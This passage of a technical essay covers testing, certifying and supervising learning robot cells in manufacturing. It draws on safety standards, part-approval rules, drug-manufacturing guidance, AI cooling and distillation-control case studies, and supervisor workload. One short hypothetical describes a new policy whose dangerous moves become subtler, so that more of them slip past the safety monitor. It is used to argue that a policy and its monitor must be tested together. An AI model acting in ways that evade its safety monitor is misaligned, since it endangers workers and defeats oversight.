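Learned policies take longer to test than settings. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports that 10 to 60 trials per setting is typical, because people have to reset the scene and large networks run slowly. That is far too few to detect a modest change. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a task like the fleet's phone packaging, where each attempt takes two to three minutes, testing each policy would take one robot 12 to 18 hours.

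*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that with 20 trials per policy, an 18-point lead still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparent winner is the worse policy. The 70% success threshold in the Siemens study, *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, would also be unreliable with 30 attempts, because a policy with a true success rate of 60% would pass about 18% of the time.

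Sequential tests need fewer trials because the tester checks the results as they come in and stops once the evidence is strong enough, using thresholds that allow for the repeated checks. Scoring partial progress instead of just success or failure reduces the number further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives an example in which 18 graded trials establish a difference that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports using up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. But a graded score can favour the wrong policy if it gives nearly full credit for a half-seated connector.

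*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes another way to save trials by combining a few real ones with many simulated ones. For example, engineers could run 100 arrangements both on the robot and in simulation. If the simulator's success rate is 4 percentage points too high on those, they subtract 4 points from its success rate on 10,000 further arrangements. The correction is still uncertain because it is estimated from only 100 real trials, so simulation cannot replace real trials.

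### When old evidence still counts

Engineers have long used the records of older machines to assess new ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that engineers typically did this for purely mechanical or hardware systems, and that software makes it harder. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes a stricter approach, in which test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. It describes reusing data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

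*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticizes plants for either reusing old evidence completely or throwing it away. In its method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs and calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them. Its example is a self-driving car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% sure that it fails no more often in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

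The tests must support the claim that the failure rate in summer is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises confidence to 89.9%, but further winter driving adds almost nothing. The 1,000 old winter scenarios replaced about 120 new summer ones.

In this example the car's software stayed the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for future work. The approach also depends on the belief that the new situation is no worse than the old one. Raising an arm's speed from 1.0 to 1.5 m/s probably makes the situation worse, because the arm carries more energy and takes longer to stop.

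Engineers can still sort the old tests by what they measured. The scanner's detection-time results remain valid, because how quickly it detects a person doesn't depend on the speed of the arm. Stopping distance, peak force and insertion quality need new tests. This sorting rarely works for a neural network, because retraining can alter any of its outputs. After each round of data collection, the Siemens team retrained the original pretrained model on all the data collected up to then, so each release was a new network rather than a small edit of the last one.

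A better policy does not always make the cell safer. Suppose the old policy attempts ten dangerous moves a month and the monitor stops nine of them. The new policy attempts only four, but they are subtler and the monitor stops two. Attempts have fallen by 60%, while the number of dangerous moves that get through has doubled from one to two. The plant therefore has to test the policy and the monitor together.

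### A request for 1.5 m/s

A plant can avoid a full retest after every change by approving a range in advance. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs, turn this into a continuously updated safety argument. Certification covers a region B of possible system states, and the plant tracks the distance from the present state S(t) to that region:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B).

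The distance is zero anywhere inside the region. Eide and Holt concede that nobody can measure the distance directly as a single number, so the plant has to track substitutes such as task records and sensor logs.

If the connector cell's approved range is 0.9 to 1.1 m/s, the learner cannot apply 1.5 m/s, and its request goes to an engineer. If the plant had instead approved speeds up to 1.5 m/s from the start, it would have needed the 1.57 m protective field from then on, and every tray visit would have stopped the arm even when it was running at 1.0 m/s.

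The range also needs testing. Stopping distance grows with speed, so a measurement at the top speed, with the heaviest load and least favourable posture, covers the lower speeds. Vibration can peak in the middle of the range, so tests at the two ends may miss it. Testing five values for each of the three settings would mean 125 combinations, and running 3,000 boards for each would take 43 days at 360 boards an hour. Engineers would test fewer combinations and rely on a model to estimate the results between them.

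Once the engineer has the request, replay and simulation are the easiest tests to run. In a replay test, the new version processes recorded sensor data and the engineer compares its decisions with the old version's. This suits a policy that chooses a force from camera images, since the plant can run 10,000 stored images through it overnight and look for forces above the limit. Recordings made at 1.0 m/s don't show how the arm shakes at 1.5 m/s, but a simulator can predict this if it models the arm's flexibility. Under TR 5469, engineers should first check that the simulator fits the purpose, can reveal faults, works correctly and matches reality, and should confirm its results with physical tests. For the connector arm, that means measuring vibration and stopping distance at several speeds up to 1.5 m/s with nobody nearby.

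The next step is to test the new version alongside the old one. A new policy can run silently, computing its decisions on live data while the old policy moves the arm, but a new speed has to be tested on a moving arm because its effects appear only at that speed. The plant would run a second cell at 1.5 m/s behind closed guards and use the first cell as the control. To detect a fall in yield from 99% to 98%, with the same significance level and chance of detection as before, each cell would need about 2,300 boards, or about six and a half hours of production. About the same number would be enough to detect a rise in field failures from 0.1% to 0.6%, but only after three months.

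In a staged release, the plant then lets the new version do more work as evidence accumulates. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini develop this idea for self-driving vehicles, containing the risk of the early stages while safe operation provides evidence for the next. The connector plant might start with 300 boards, which would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate if all are good, and then go on to 3,000. It could run only one cell at 1.5 m/s until boards from that cell have gone through artificial ageing. The worker should return only after engineers have lengthened the protective field.

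Drift detection continues after release. An alarm should compare each week's speed with the approved value of 1.0 m/s, because comparing it with the previous week's speed could miss a slow climb to 1.5 m/s. The surroundings can also drift, for example when boards arrive from a new supplier. Eide and Holt recommend recertifying the system in that case, because the old baseline is no longer a valid reference.

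Version records make all these comparisons possible. For each board, the plant should record the settings, the gripper, the safety configuration and a hash of the model file (a short code that changes whenever the file does). The hash changes constantly in systems that learn continuously, so Eide and Holt propose checking those systems against an approved range of change instead.

If something goes wrong at 1.5 m/s, the cell can return automatically to 1.0 m/s, the last approved setting. It should finish the current cycle before switching, because changing speed mid-movement could produce an untested path. If wear has made 1.0 m/s unacceptable too, the cell needs to stop.

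With 20 checks a day and a 1% false alarm rate, automatic return would send the cell back without cause about every five days. Eide and Holt deal with a similar problem by waiting for a second observation or other evidence to confirm a single bad capability score before acting on it. Events such as a collision or a breach of a force limit are exceptions and trigger a safe stop at once. Any confirmed failure that led to recertification becomes a compulsory case in the new tests.

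### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 gives an example scheme for classifying AI by its connection to safety functions. Level A is AI inside a safety-related system, and Level B is AI that engineers use only to develop one. Level C is AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly. Level D is AI that has no effect on the safety function because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour. The scheme allows learning during operation only at Level D.

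The connector learner could be at Level C, even though it cannot write to the safety controller. The example given for Level C is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the safety system has to act. With a 9-second cycle, the worker would visit the trays about 11% more often, so the protective field might have to stop the arm more often. If that counts as changing the demand rate, the learner is at Level C and would be allowed to learn only offline.

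An engineer could reply that the safety function was designed for more frequent visits, so the extra ones make no difference. TR 5469 does not settle this, because it is guidance, its classification is only an example, and its wording elsewhere is softer. There, systems that change their own behaviour are to be "considered very carefully" before use at Levels A to C. Another of its examples is close to the connector case. A model estimates an operator's minimum safe distance, and its estimates become wrong when someone increases the machine's speed without updating the model.

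ISO (2021) made the same distinction in ISO/TR 22100-5, its guidance on machine learning in machinery. The guidance covers learning systems designed to act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond them.

The successor to TR 5469 is the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, a project since May 2024, is to contain requirements, while Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. According to the British standards body BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. The comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and a committee draft normally needs at least one more vote before publication. TR 5469 therefore remains the main reference for a plant designing a learning cell in late 2026. It describes the problem of learning during operation well but gives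 no test that a learning system could pass.

### Frozen models or continuous learning

Freezing a model lets somebody test each version before it runs and identify it after an accident, but the settings become outdated between releases. Suppose gripper wear reduces the connector cell's output by a further 1% each week until somebody adjusts the settings. The average loss is about 2%, or 7 boards an hour, with a release every four weeks, and about 0.5% with weekly releases. Weekly releases are feasible because a 3,000-board test takes just over eight hours. Continuous learning therefore has much less of an advantage if the plant can test quickly. A frozen model also needs drift detection, because it can become less safe as the cell wears.

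Continuous learning within bounds can adjust to wear from hour to hour, and could slow the arm as soon as a worn gripper starts to slip. It requires more testing at the beginning, because the plant has to approve the whole range of settings, and safety distances that suit the fastest permitted speed. It also complicates investigations, because the settings at the moment a worker is hurt may have been in use for less than 43 minutes.

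The choice should depend on whether engineers can test everything the learner can reach. With three settings in a narrow range, they can test nearly all of it. It then matters less that each version lasts only 256 boards, because every version falls within a range they have already examined. No comparable range exists for a neural network's weights, because a small change in the weights may greatly change what the arm does. For policies, the better approach is to freeze the model, update it in batches and test each release.

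The connector plant could combine the two by freezing any learned policy and letting the speed vary between 0.9 and 1.1 m/s. At 1.1 m/s, the arm needs a protective field of 1.18 m, not counting the extra margin for a software fault, and that field doesn't reach the trays. If the arm travels 2 metres per cycle, running at 1.1 m/s would raise output by about 2%, compared with 7% at 1.5 m/s. To get the full 7%, the plant would have to approve 1.5 m/s as a separate release and move the trays at least 27 cm further from the arm.

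## Changes to the product and its approved manufacturing process

Speeding up a cell may also change the product. The customer approved boards made by a particular process, and a different process can change a part's properties even when its dimensions still match the drawing. Many steels, for example, come out harder if they cool faster. A learner can also propose changing the drawing to make the part easier to produce.

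Suppose the customer requires each connector to withstand a pull of at least 35 N. At the original speed, the average pull-out force is 50 N with a standard deviation of 5 N, so about 0.13% of connectors are too weak. If faster pressing scrapes some plating off the pins and the average drops to 47 N, the share rises to 0.82%, six times as many, though every board may still pass the electrical test.

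A pull test destroys the connection, so the plant can test only a sample. It would need to test about 1,600 connectors from each process to detect this change by counting weak ones, but only about 44 from each by comparing average pull-out forces. Both figures assume the same significance level and chance of detection as the earlier comparisons.

### Part approval in the car industry

Carmakers approve the process along with the part. Under the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) manual *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (2006), a supplier shows that it understands the customer's requirements and that its process can meet them consistently in a real production run at the quoted rate. Some later changes reopen the approval. Examples from the training company 16949 Store include modified tools, a different plant and a new inspection method. The supplier notifies the customer, who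 either requires a new submission or formally waives it.

The German counterpart is VDA's *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026), a non-binding recommendation from the country's car industry association. A team from several departments considers whether each planned change affects legal requirements; the part's fit, form, function, reliability or safety; the customer's handling of the part; or the customer's drawings. If it affects any of these, or if the team is not sure, the supplier has to involve the customer. The supplier may make a relevant change to the approved process without involving the customer only if it has enough evidence that the change will not affect the customer and judges the risk acceptable.

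The rule about uncertainty matters for a robot that learns. If a plant has never pull-tested a connector pressed at the new speed, it does not know whether the connection is weaker, so it has to ask.

The customer should respond within two weeks. If it doesn't, the supplier asks again with a new deadline, and if that also passes without a response, the supplier may approve the change itself. The connector learner makes about 470 decisions in two weeks, so the plant needs the customer to approve a range of settings in advance. The two companies could arrange this when they agree the scope of each approval beforehand, as VDA recommends, although VDA's examples are product families and groups of production lines rather than ranges of settings.

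### The design space in drug manufacturing

Drug makers have a formal version of such a range, called a design space in Guideline Q8 of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and manufacturers. It is the set of combinations of material properties and process parameters that the manufacturer has shown to assure quality. The manufacturer proposes the design space and the regulator assesses it. According to the guideline's glossary, as quoted by Process Development Forum, "Working within the design space is not considered as a change." Moving outside it is a change and normally starts a regulatory approval process.

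A later guideline from ICH, Q12, gives the example of a powder blender. One version fixes the blender at 20 revolutions per minute for 20 minutes, or 400 turns. Another has a design space of 10 to 20 revolutions per minute and 15 to 25 minutes, so a batch may get from 150 to 500 turns. The manufacturer has to show that the powder is well mixed across that range.

Safe limits for each setting do not guarantee that every combination is safe. Suppose that in the connector cell, with a pressing force of 40 N, the peak force on the board is 50 N at 1.0 m/s and 56 N at 1.1 m/s, and that each extra newton of pressing force adds one newton to the peak. Pressing at 45 N is acceptable at 1.0 m/s, where the peak is 55 N, but at 1.1 m/s the peak is 61 N, above the 60 N limit. The plant would have to exclude such combinations from the approved range.

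Because the design space includes the materials, the process can leave it even if the learner changes nothing. For example, boards from a new supplier may be too brittle for a force that the old ones withstood. The design space covers only product quality, so the learner must also stay within the limits that protect the worker.

### Annex 22 and models that keep learning

A design space limits the range of allowed settings, whether a person or software changes them. European drug regulators have proposed restricting the software too. *Annex 22*, a draft on artificial intelligence that the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S) and the European Commission released for consultation in July 2025, would add to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product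 quality or data integrity.

The draft accepts frozen models in critical GMP applications. It states that models that continuously and automatically learn during use "should not be used" in these applications, and neither should models that may give different outputs for identical inputs, including large language models.

Suppose a robot crimps metal caps onto vials of an injectable drug, and a poor seal would let bacteria in. A learner that kept updating its model to adjust the crimping force would fall under the exclusion, even if every force it could choose were inside the approved design space. A frozen network that chose the force from a camera image could be acceptable if it always gave the same force for the same image. A learner that only shortened the arm's route between two trays might fall outside the draft's scope if the route had no direct effect on the drug.

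Frozen models would still need monitoring. Under the draft, the plant has to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process, including the physical objects the model uses as input, and decide whether to retest. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, gives an example of why this is needed. His client had a model that rated the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. It was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, then used at a packaging site. The deviation descriptions there lacked words such as "sterile", and the model rated every deviation medium or low. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked plausible on its own. Somebody noticed the pattern only after comparing several months of ratings by site.

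The final annex may drop the draft's exclusion of learning models. The draft drew about 1,300 comments. Brendan Cuddy of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) told Cell & Gene (2026), a trade publication, that the feedback clearly emphasised judging AI by its use and risk rather than purely by its type of technology. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* listed questions for experts at a workshop that began on 30 June 2026. They included how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and how a plant should validate them. EMA had expected to finish by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. In November 2026 Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft.

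### Machines that design what they build

Researchers have also built systems that change the design to suit the robot. In *Blox-Net* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o, which handles text and images, designs structures from simple blocks. It generates several designs and selects the best based on stability and resemblance to the intended object.

A physics simulator then disturbs the design in controlled ways, and the system adjusts it so that a robot can build it more reliably. If a block's centre of mass lies 1 mm inside the edge of the block below, a placement error of 2 mm could tip it off. Moving the block 2 mm inwards on the plan leaves a margin of 3 mm, and the structure looks almost the same.

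Finally, a robot arm with a stereo camera on its wrist and a suction gripper builds the structure from 3D-printed blocks on a plate. The arm can tilt the plate to slide the blocks back into their tray, which removes much of the manual resetting that slows other robot experiments. The method assumes that the blocks are cuboids and cylinders lying in stable positions within the arm's reach. The selection criteria are also much simpler than a product specification, because the structure doesn't have to carry loads in use or last for years.

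In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the result informs the next choice. One at Boston University searched for plastic shapes that absorb energy well when crushed, which is useful in protective padding. It printed a shape, crushed it in a testing machine and used Bayesian optimisation to choose the next one.

The energy a shape absorbs is the area under its force curve,

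E = ∫F dx,

where F is the force at each point of the crush and x is the distance crushed. If the object behind the padding can tolerate 1,000 N, an ideal pad pushes back with exactly 1,000 N throughout. Over 20 mm it absorbs 20 joules. A pad that behaves like a spring, with a force rising steadily from zero to 1,000 N, absorbs only 10 joules, so its efficiency is 50%.

The Boston loop therefore measured the property the shape was meant to provide, whereas a production learner that redesigns a part to save time usually measures only the time. Even if a shape did well in the crush test, a padding maker would still need to find out how it behaves after years of heat, damp and repeated small knocks. Both systems are laboratory demonstrations and made no parts for sale.

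### A request for a wider chamfer

Each connector pin has a chamfer, a sloped edge at its tip that guides it into its hole. Suppose the chamfer is 45° and 0.2 mm wide, and the learner generates a request to widen it to 0.5 mm. The wider chamfer would let pins slide in when the board is up to 0.5 mm out of place, instead of 0.2 mm. If board offsets have a standard deviation of 0.2 mm, the share of connectors that go in without a search rises from 68% to 99%. If searches average 1.5 seconds, the cycle falls from 10 seconds to about 9.5, and output rises from 360 to 377 boards an hour.

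The wider chamfer also shortens the straight part of the pin, which grips the hole and carries the current. In a 2 mm board, the contact length falls from 1.8 to 1.5 mm, so the contact area shrinks by 17%. If the grip shrinks in proportion, the average pull-out force drops from 50 N to about 42 N. With the same scatter as before, 9% of connectors would then fall below the 35 N minimum, affecting about 34 boards an hour.

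If electrical resistance is inversely proportional to the area, it rises by 20%, and so does the heat at a given current. A contact that ran 25 °C above its surroundings would then run about 30 °C above them. Actual resistance also depends on how hard the surfaces press together, so someone has to measure it.

The faster cycle is not evidence about any of this. The arm finishes when the pins are seated, before the board carries current in a product or anything pulls on the connector, so the cycle would be just as short whether the new connectors were all sound or all too weak.

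VDA's list of evidence covers most of the checks in this table. The second column lists who would normally be able to do them.

| What to check again | Who checks it | Why the chamfer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing and dimensions | Connector maker and customer's design engineer | The approved shape has changed |
| Pull-out force, resistance and heating at full load | Test laboratory | The contact area is smaller |
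| Vibration, temperature cycles and corrosion | Test laboratory | A weaker grip may loosen over the years |
| Failure analysis and inspection plan | Product and process engineers | The connector may now seat at a slight tilt |
| Gauges and inspection cameras | Quality engineer | An image classifier learned from the old edge |
| Force limits, search width and output at full rate | Production engineer | Earlier trials used the old connector |
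| Pin shape near the worker | Safety engineer | A narrower tip concentrates the pressure of a collision |

The connector maker is a separate company, which adds another approval. VDA's rules require a separate procedure for a standard catalogue part only if its specification has been modified. The plant would then need the connector's approval before completing its own. It can reuse earlier documents whose content has not changed, such as the evidence that the board's circuit traces are correct.

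### Who answers for a design that no engineer chose

Both industries assign responsibility by role, so people and companies remain responsible for a change even when software proposes it. VDA makes the supplier responsible for releasing the product and the process. A supplier that also develops the product is responsible for analysing how the design could fail. The PIC/S draft makes a process expert responsible for the description of what a model is for, and it requires the drug manufacturer to review the model's documentation even when another company trained the model.

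However, the person who signs off on the change has a harder job than usual. An engineer who chose a 0.2 mm chamfer can explain that a wider one would have left too little contact area. The learner's records contain only insertion times and board offsets, so they can show why a 0.5 mm chamfer makes insertion faster but not why the engineer chose 0.2 mm.

Engineers often inherit dimensions that nobody can explain, and for the properties on the test list, thorough test results are a better reason to trust a part than a good explanation of its design. For a property that nobody listed, however, the original designer's reasons may be the only warning. The plant should therefore have an engineer write down what the part must do before the software starts proposing shapes. The proposal should then go to someone who can reject it without having to suggest a faster one.

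### Tracing a board to a software version

If a board fails in the field after three months, the manufacturer will want to know which other boards were made with the same version of the learner's settings. Without a record linking each board's serial number to a settings version, it may have to suspect every board made since the last known good one. At 8,640 boards a day, three months' production is nearly 780,000 boards. If the record shows that the failed board's version was used for 256 boards, the manufacturer can start with those.

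Such short versions are hard to judge, however. Even at the old field failure rate of 0.1%, a batch of 256 boards has a 23% chance of containing at least one failure, so a single failed board proves little about its version. If the plant releases one version a week, each covers about 60,000 boards. About 60 of these would fail at the old rate and about 360 at a rate of 0.6%, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if that version were faulty, the plant would have 60,000 boards to recall. A plant with a continuously changing learner can partly solve this problem by grouping failures by each board's recorded speed and force instead of by version number.

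The customer may not receive these records automatically. VDA's documentation of software versions covers software that is part of the product, and its approval procedure excludes production facilities, which include the learner. However, the supplier must record all changes to the product and process in a part history that the customer always receives. If every revision by the connector learner counted as a change, the history would gain more than 12,000 entries a year. A more useful agreement would record each approved range and new model release in the part history, and give the customer access to the settings for any board that fails.

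## What the people in charge do, and how well they can do it

People still have to choose a learning cell's score and limits, demonstrate and correct the task, approve proposed changes, watch the running system and stop it when something goes wrong. A small plant may give all these jobs to one engineer, but each needs different information and allows a different amount of time. Staff at the connector cell might divide the work as follows.

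| Job | Who does it | What they see | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the score and limits | Process and safety engineers | Test reports, costs, stopping distances | Days or weeks |
| Demonstrating and correcting | Trained operator | The arm, or camera views of it | About a second |
| Approving changes | Process engineer | The proposed value and the evidence sent with it | 43 minutes until the next proposal |
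| Watching | Operator of several cells | Alarms, trends, camera views | Minutes, while faulty boards pile up |
| Stopping | Anyone nearby | The arm itself | Often less than a second |

A person with a stop button can't replace the protective field. If someone needs one second to notice a danger and press the button, an arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels 1 m in that time and another 15 cm while braking. The button is more useful for problems that develop slowly, such as a grinding gearbox or a series of cracked boards.

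People have the most time when they are choosing limits, but the task is harder than it looks. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials in which a learner ran the cooling plant of a university and of a commercial building. The researchers worked with the buildings' managers and Trane, which supplied the control systems, to write down 59 limits on the learner's actions and 24 on measured quantities. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted and left the learner with no permitted action. Others forbade things that the existing controller did.

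The team found these mistakes because an over-restricted learner visibly stops or wastes energy, but a missing limit has no visible effect until something goes wrong.

People have little time to think when they correct a robot, and the quality of their corrections suffers. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stalled. By the study's measure, their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, so the study treats corrections as soft guidance in training. A stall is also easy to notice, whereas if a learner makes the arm cut a corner at higher speed, the job appears to be going well.

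### Google's cooling, from advice to control

Google's data centres show why a plant might stop asking people to approve each action. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports energy savings of around 40% in those cooling systems.

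The operators prompted the next step. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018), the advice had taught them some new practices, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand.

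The version of its data-centre cooling software that Google announced in August 2018 takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use. It discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against limits that the operators defined. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen actions against a second set of limits before carrying them out. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, which returns the cooling to its conventional rules.

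A five-minute interval means 288 decisions a day. If a person needed only one minute to check each, approval would take nearly five hours a day.

Over nine months of direct control, the improvement over the historical baseline grew from 12% to around 30%. That was about ten percentage points less than when people approved the changes, but the gap doesn't show that human approval improved the results, because Google had deliberately confined the automatic system to a narrower operating range, which it planned to widen later. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other sites can achieve.

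The trials with Trane had a better comparison. The learner and a conventional controller alternated days for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learner used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the conventional controller.

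The learner could act only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional system if the learner broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learner off if uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it on again by hand. This made the learner easier to stop than to restart, which is sensible for a robot cell too.

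*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the Trane trials as reinforcement learning but not Google's own cooling, on the grounds that no known public primary source establishes the method Google used. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in Google's data centres. It matters more to operators that the Trane learner retrained every day on all the data so far, because this meant they were supervising a slightly different controller each morning.

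### The distillation column at JSR

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR automated the control of a plant's distillation column, which separates two substances with similar boiling points. Experienced operators had been setting the valves by hand because existing automatic methods couldn't handle sudden disturbances from rain or snow. The new controller had to keep the liquid levels right and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

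According to Yokogawa (2022), the controller first learned in a simulator that the team built from the plant's design data. The team checked what it would have done with past operating data, including during problems. They then tested its instructions on live data, checking among other things whether veteran operators were satisfied with them. The controller ran the column only after these tests, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a plan for malfunctions. It ran for 35 days (840 hours) in January and February 2022, at the end of an 18-month project. Yokogawa reports that people only needed to monitor it and that the products met the required standards.

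The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for almost a year in all. ENEOS Materials, which had taken over that part of JSR, then formally adopted the controller. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40% less steam than manual control and that the same model stayed in use after the plant was modified. Yokogawa has since installed several such controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) claims that they cut the use of steam and amine, the chemical that removes acid gas, by 10–15% and significantly reduced manual intervention, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. All these figures are Yokogawa's own, and it doesn't say in its announcements how often operators intervened.

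The two cases differ most in what happens when somebody switches the learner off. Google's cooling goes back to an automatic controller, but the column had none that could do the job, so its operators presumably have to set the valves by hand again after months of not needing to.

### One supervisor for many cells

Suppose each cell in a plant needs help every 30 minutes and each request takes two minutes to handle. Ten cells create 40 minutes of work an hour, which one person can manage. If the requests come at random times, a stopped cell waits about one minute on average before the person gets to it.

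Twenty cells make 40 requests for help an hour, which take 80 minutes to handle. One supervisor can handle only 30 of them, so cells have to wait. If each cell stands still until it gets help, a typical cell runs for 30 minutes, waits about eight and takes two to fix. A quarter of the plant's capacity is then idle, the equivalent of five connector cells, or 1,800 boards an hour. A second supervisor would recover most of that capacity.

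Averages also don't show the worst cases, such as a bad batch of connectors stopping all ten cells of the smaller plant at once. The last cell would then wait 18 minutes for help. If the same person also had to approve each learner's changes, ten cells would send about 14 proposals an hour. At three minutes each, reading them would take 42 minutes, on top of the 40 minutes of help.

Published figures suggest that a supervisor could sometimes handle more robots than this. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, let a real arm practise four tasks and timed how long a person spent restoring the scene when an automatic reset failed. They estimate the share of one person's time that N robots would take as

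N × (intervention time)/(running time).

In the disk-insertion task, the person spent 21 seconds on failed resets during 2,472 seconds of running, so ten robots would take up 8.5% of their time. The other tasks gave 22–31%, compared with 67% for ten connector cells. Qiao and colleagues make clear that they extrapolated from one robot. The percentages also count only failed resets. The trained robots still failed in 24 of 80 test attempts, and on a production line somebody would have to deal with those failures too.

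Warehouses already use remote supervisors. Plus One Robotics makes vision software for robots that pick up goods, and its robots send a request for help when their confidence falls below a threshold. A "crew chief" then sees the robot's view and points out the correct pick (Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving*). Logistics Matters' *Supervised autonomy* describes a crew chief in Texas who supervises many robots around the world. In an interview with Robotics & Automation News (2026), the company argued that designers should plan from the start for at least an hour between interventions. At one request an hour, twenty cells would create 40 minutes of work instead of 80.

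However, an engineer can reduce the number of requests for help by lowering the confidence threshold, and the robot will then make more of its mistakes without asking for help. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends publishing intervention rates with details of the detector and its calibration.

The definition of the intervention rate matters too, because a share of time does not show how often a person has to step in. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm, measured as the share of time steps in which a person was in control. A share of 5% could mean one three-minute takeover an hour or 36 five-second takeovers, and such frequent interruptions would make it almost impossible to supervise anything else. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds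 of further training, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, although ARMADA started from a higher rate.

When several robots need help at once, software can decide which goes first. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) judges such rules by the fleet's total reward relative to the human time it uses. Its rule normally sends people to stuck robots first, then to robots that are unsure what to do, then to those likely to get stuck. Early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, because people's time is better spent teaching the others. In tests with 100 simulated robots, and with four real arms and two remote supervisors, the rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much reward per unit of human effort as the alternatives.

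The method assumes that all supervisors would act alike, an assumption that *IIFL* (2023) drops. The method is also designed to improve output. A plant could use it to rank requests about misplaced connectors, but the safety controller has to respond to any danger to a person at once rather than leave it in the queue.

### What watching does to attention and skill

Workload calculations don't account for changes in a supervisor's alertness. Hoque and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people can't concentrate on many robots at once and tire over long periods. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half hour. This gets worse as the robots improve, because the supervisor has fewer problems to spot.

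Poor interfaces also increase workload and draw attention to the wrong places, according to evidence cited in *Attune* (2026), a paper on remote monitoring of machines such as delivery and rescue robots. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) studied a simulated search-and-rescue mission and concluded that people need to be able to step in on their own initiative as well as answer the robot's requests. Neither setting is a factory, but the second conclusion probably applies there too, because a robot can request help only with problems that its software detects.

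Over-reliance differs from tiredness because even a fully alert person may trust a system too much. Suppose a cell raises 20 alarms a shift and one alarm in 400 is real. Over 20 shifts, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 399 times and wrong once, so they learn to dismiss alarms. The quality staff who approved the drug packaging site's plausible ratings one by one made a similar mistake.

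Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automated process control leaves people to take over in the hardest situations while depriving them of the practice they need to do so. The distillation column fits her description. If its controller failed four times a year and five crews shared the shifts, each crew would take over less than once a year on average. Yokogawa's announcements describe the end of manual inputs as a safety benefit because it prevents human error, but they report no test of whether operators can still run the column by hand.

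The first crews' opinion of the controller's instructions was worth asking for because they had years of manual experience, but later crews may have none. To give them some, the plant could schedule manual shifts or let crews practise on a simulator like the one used to train the controller. In the connector cell, an engineer could switch off the learner a few times a year and tune the speed and force by hand.

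### Approving a change by its score

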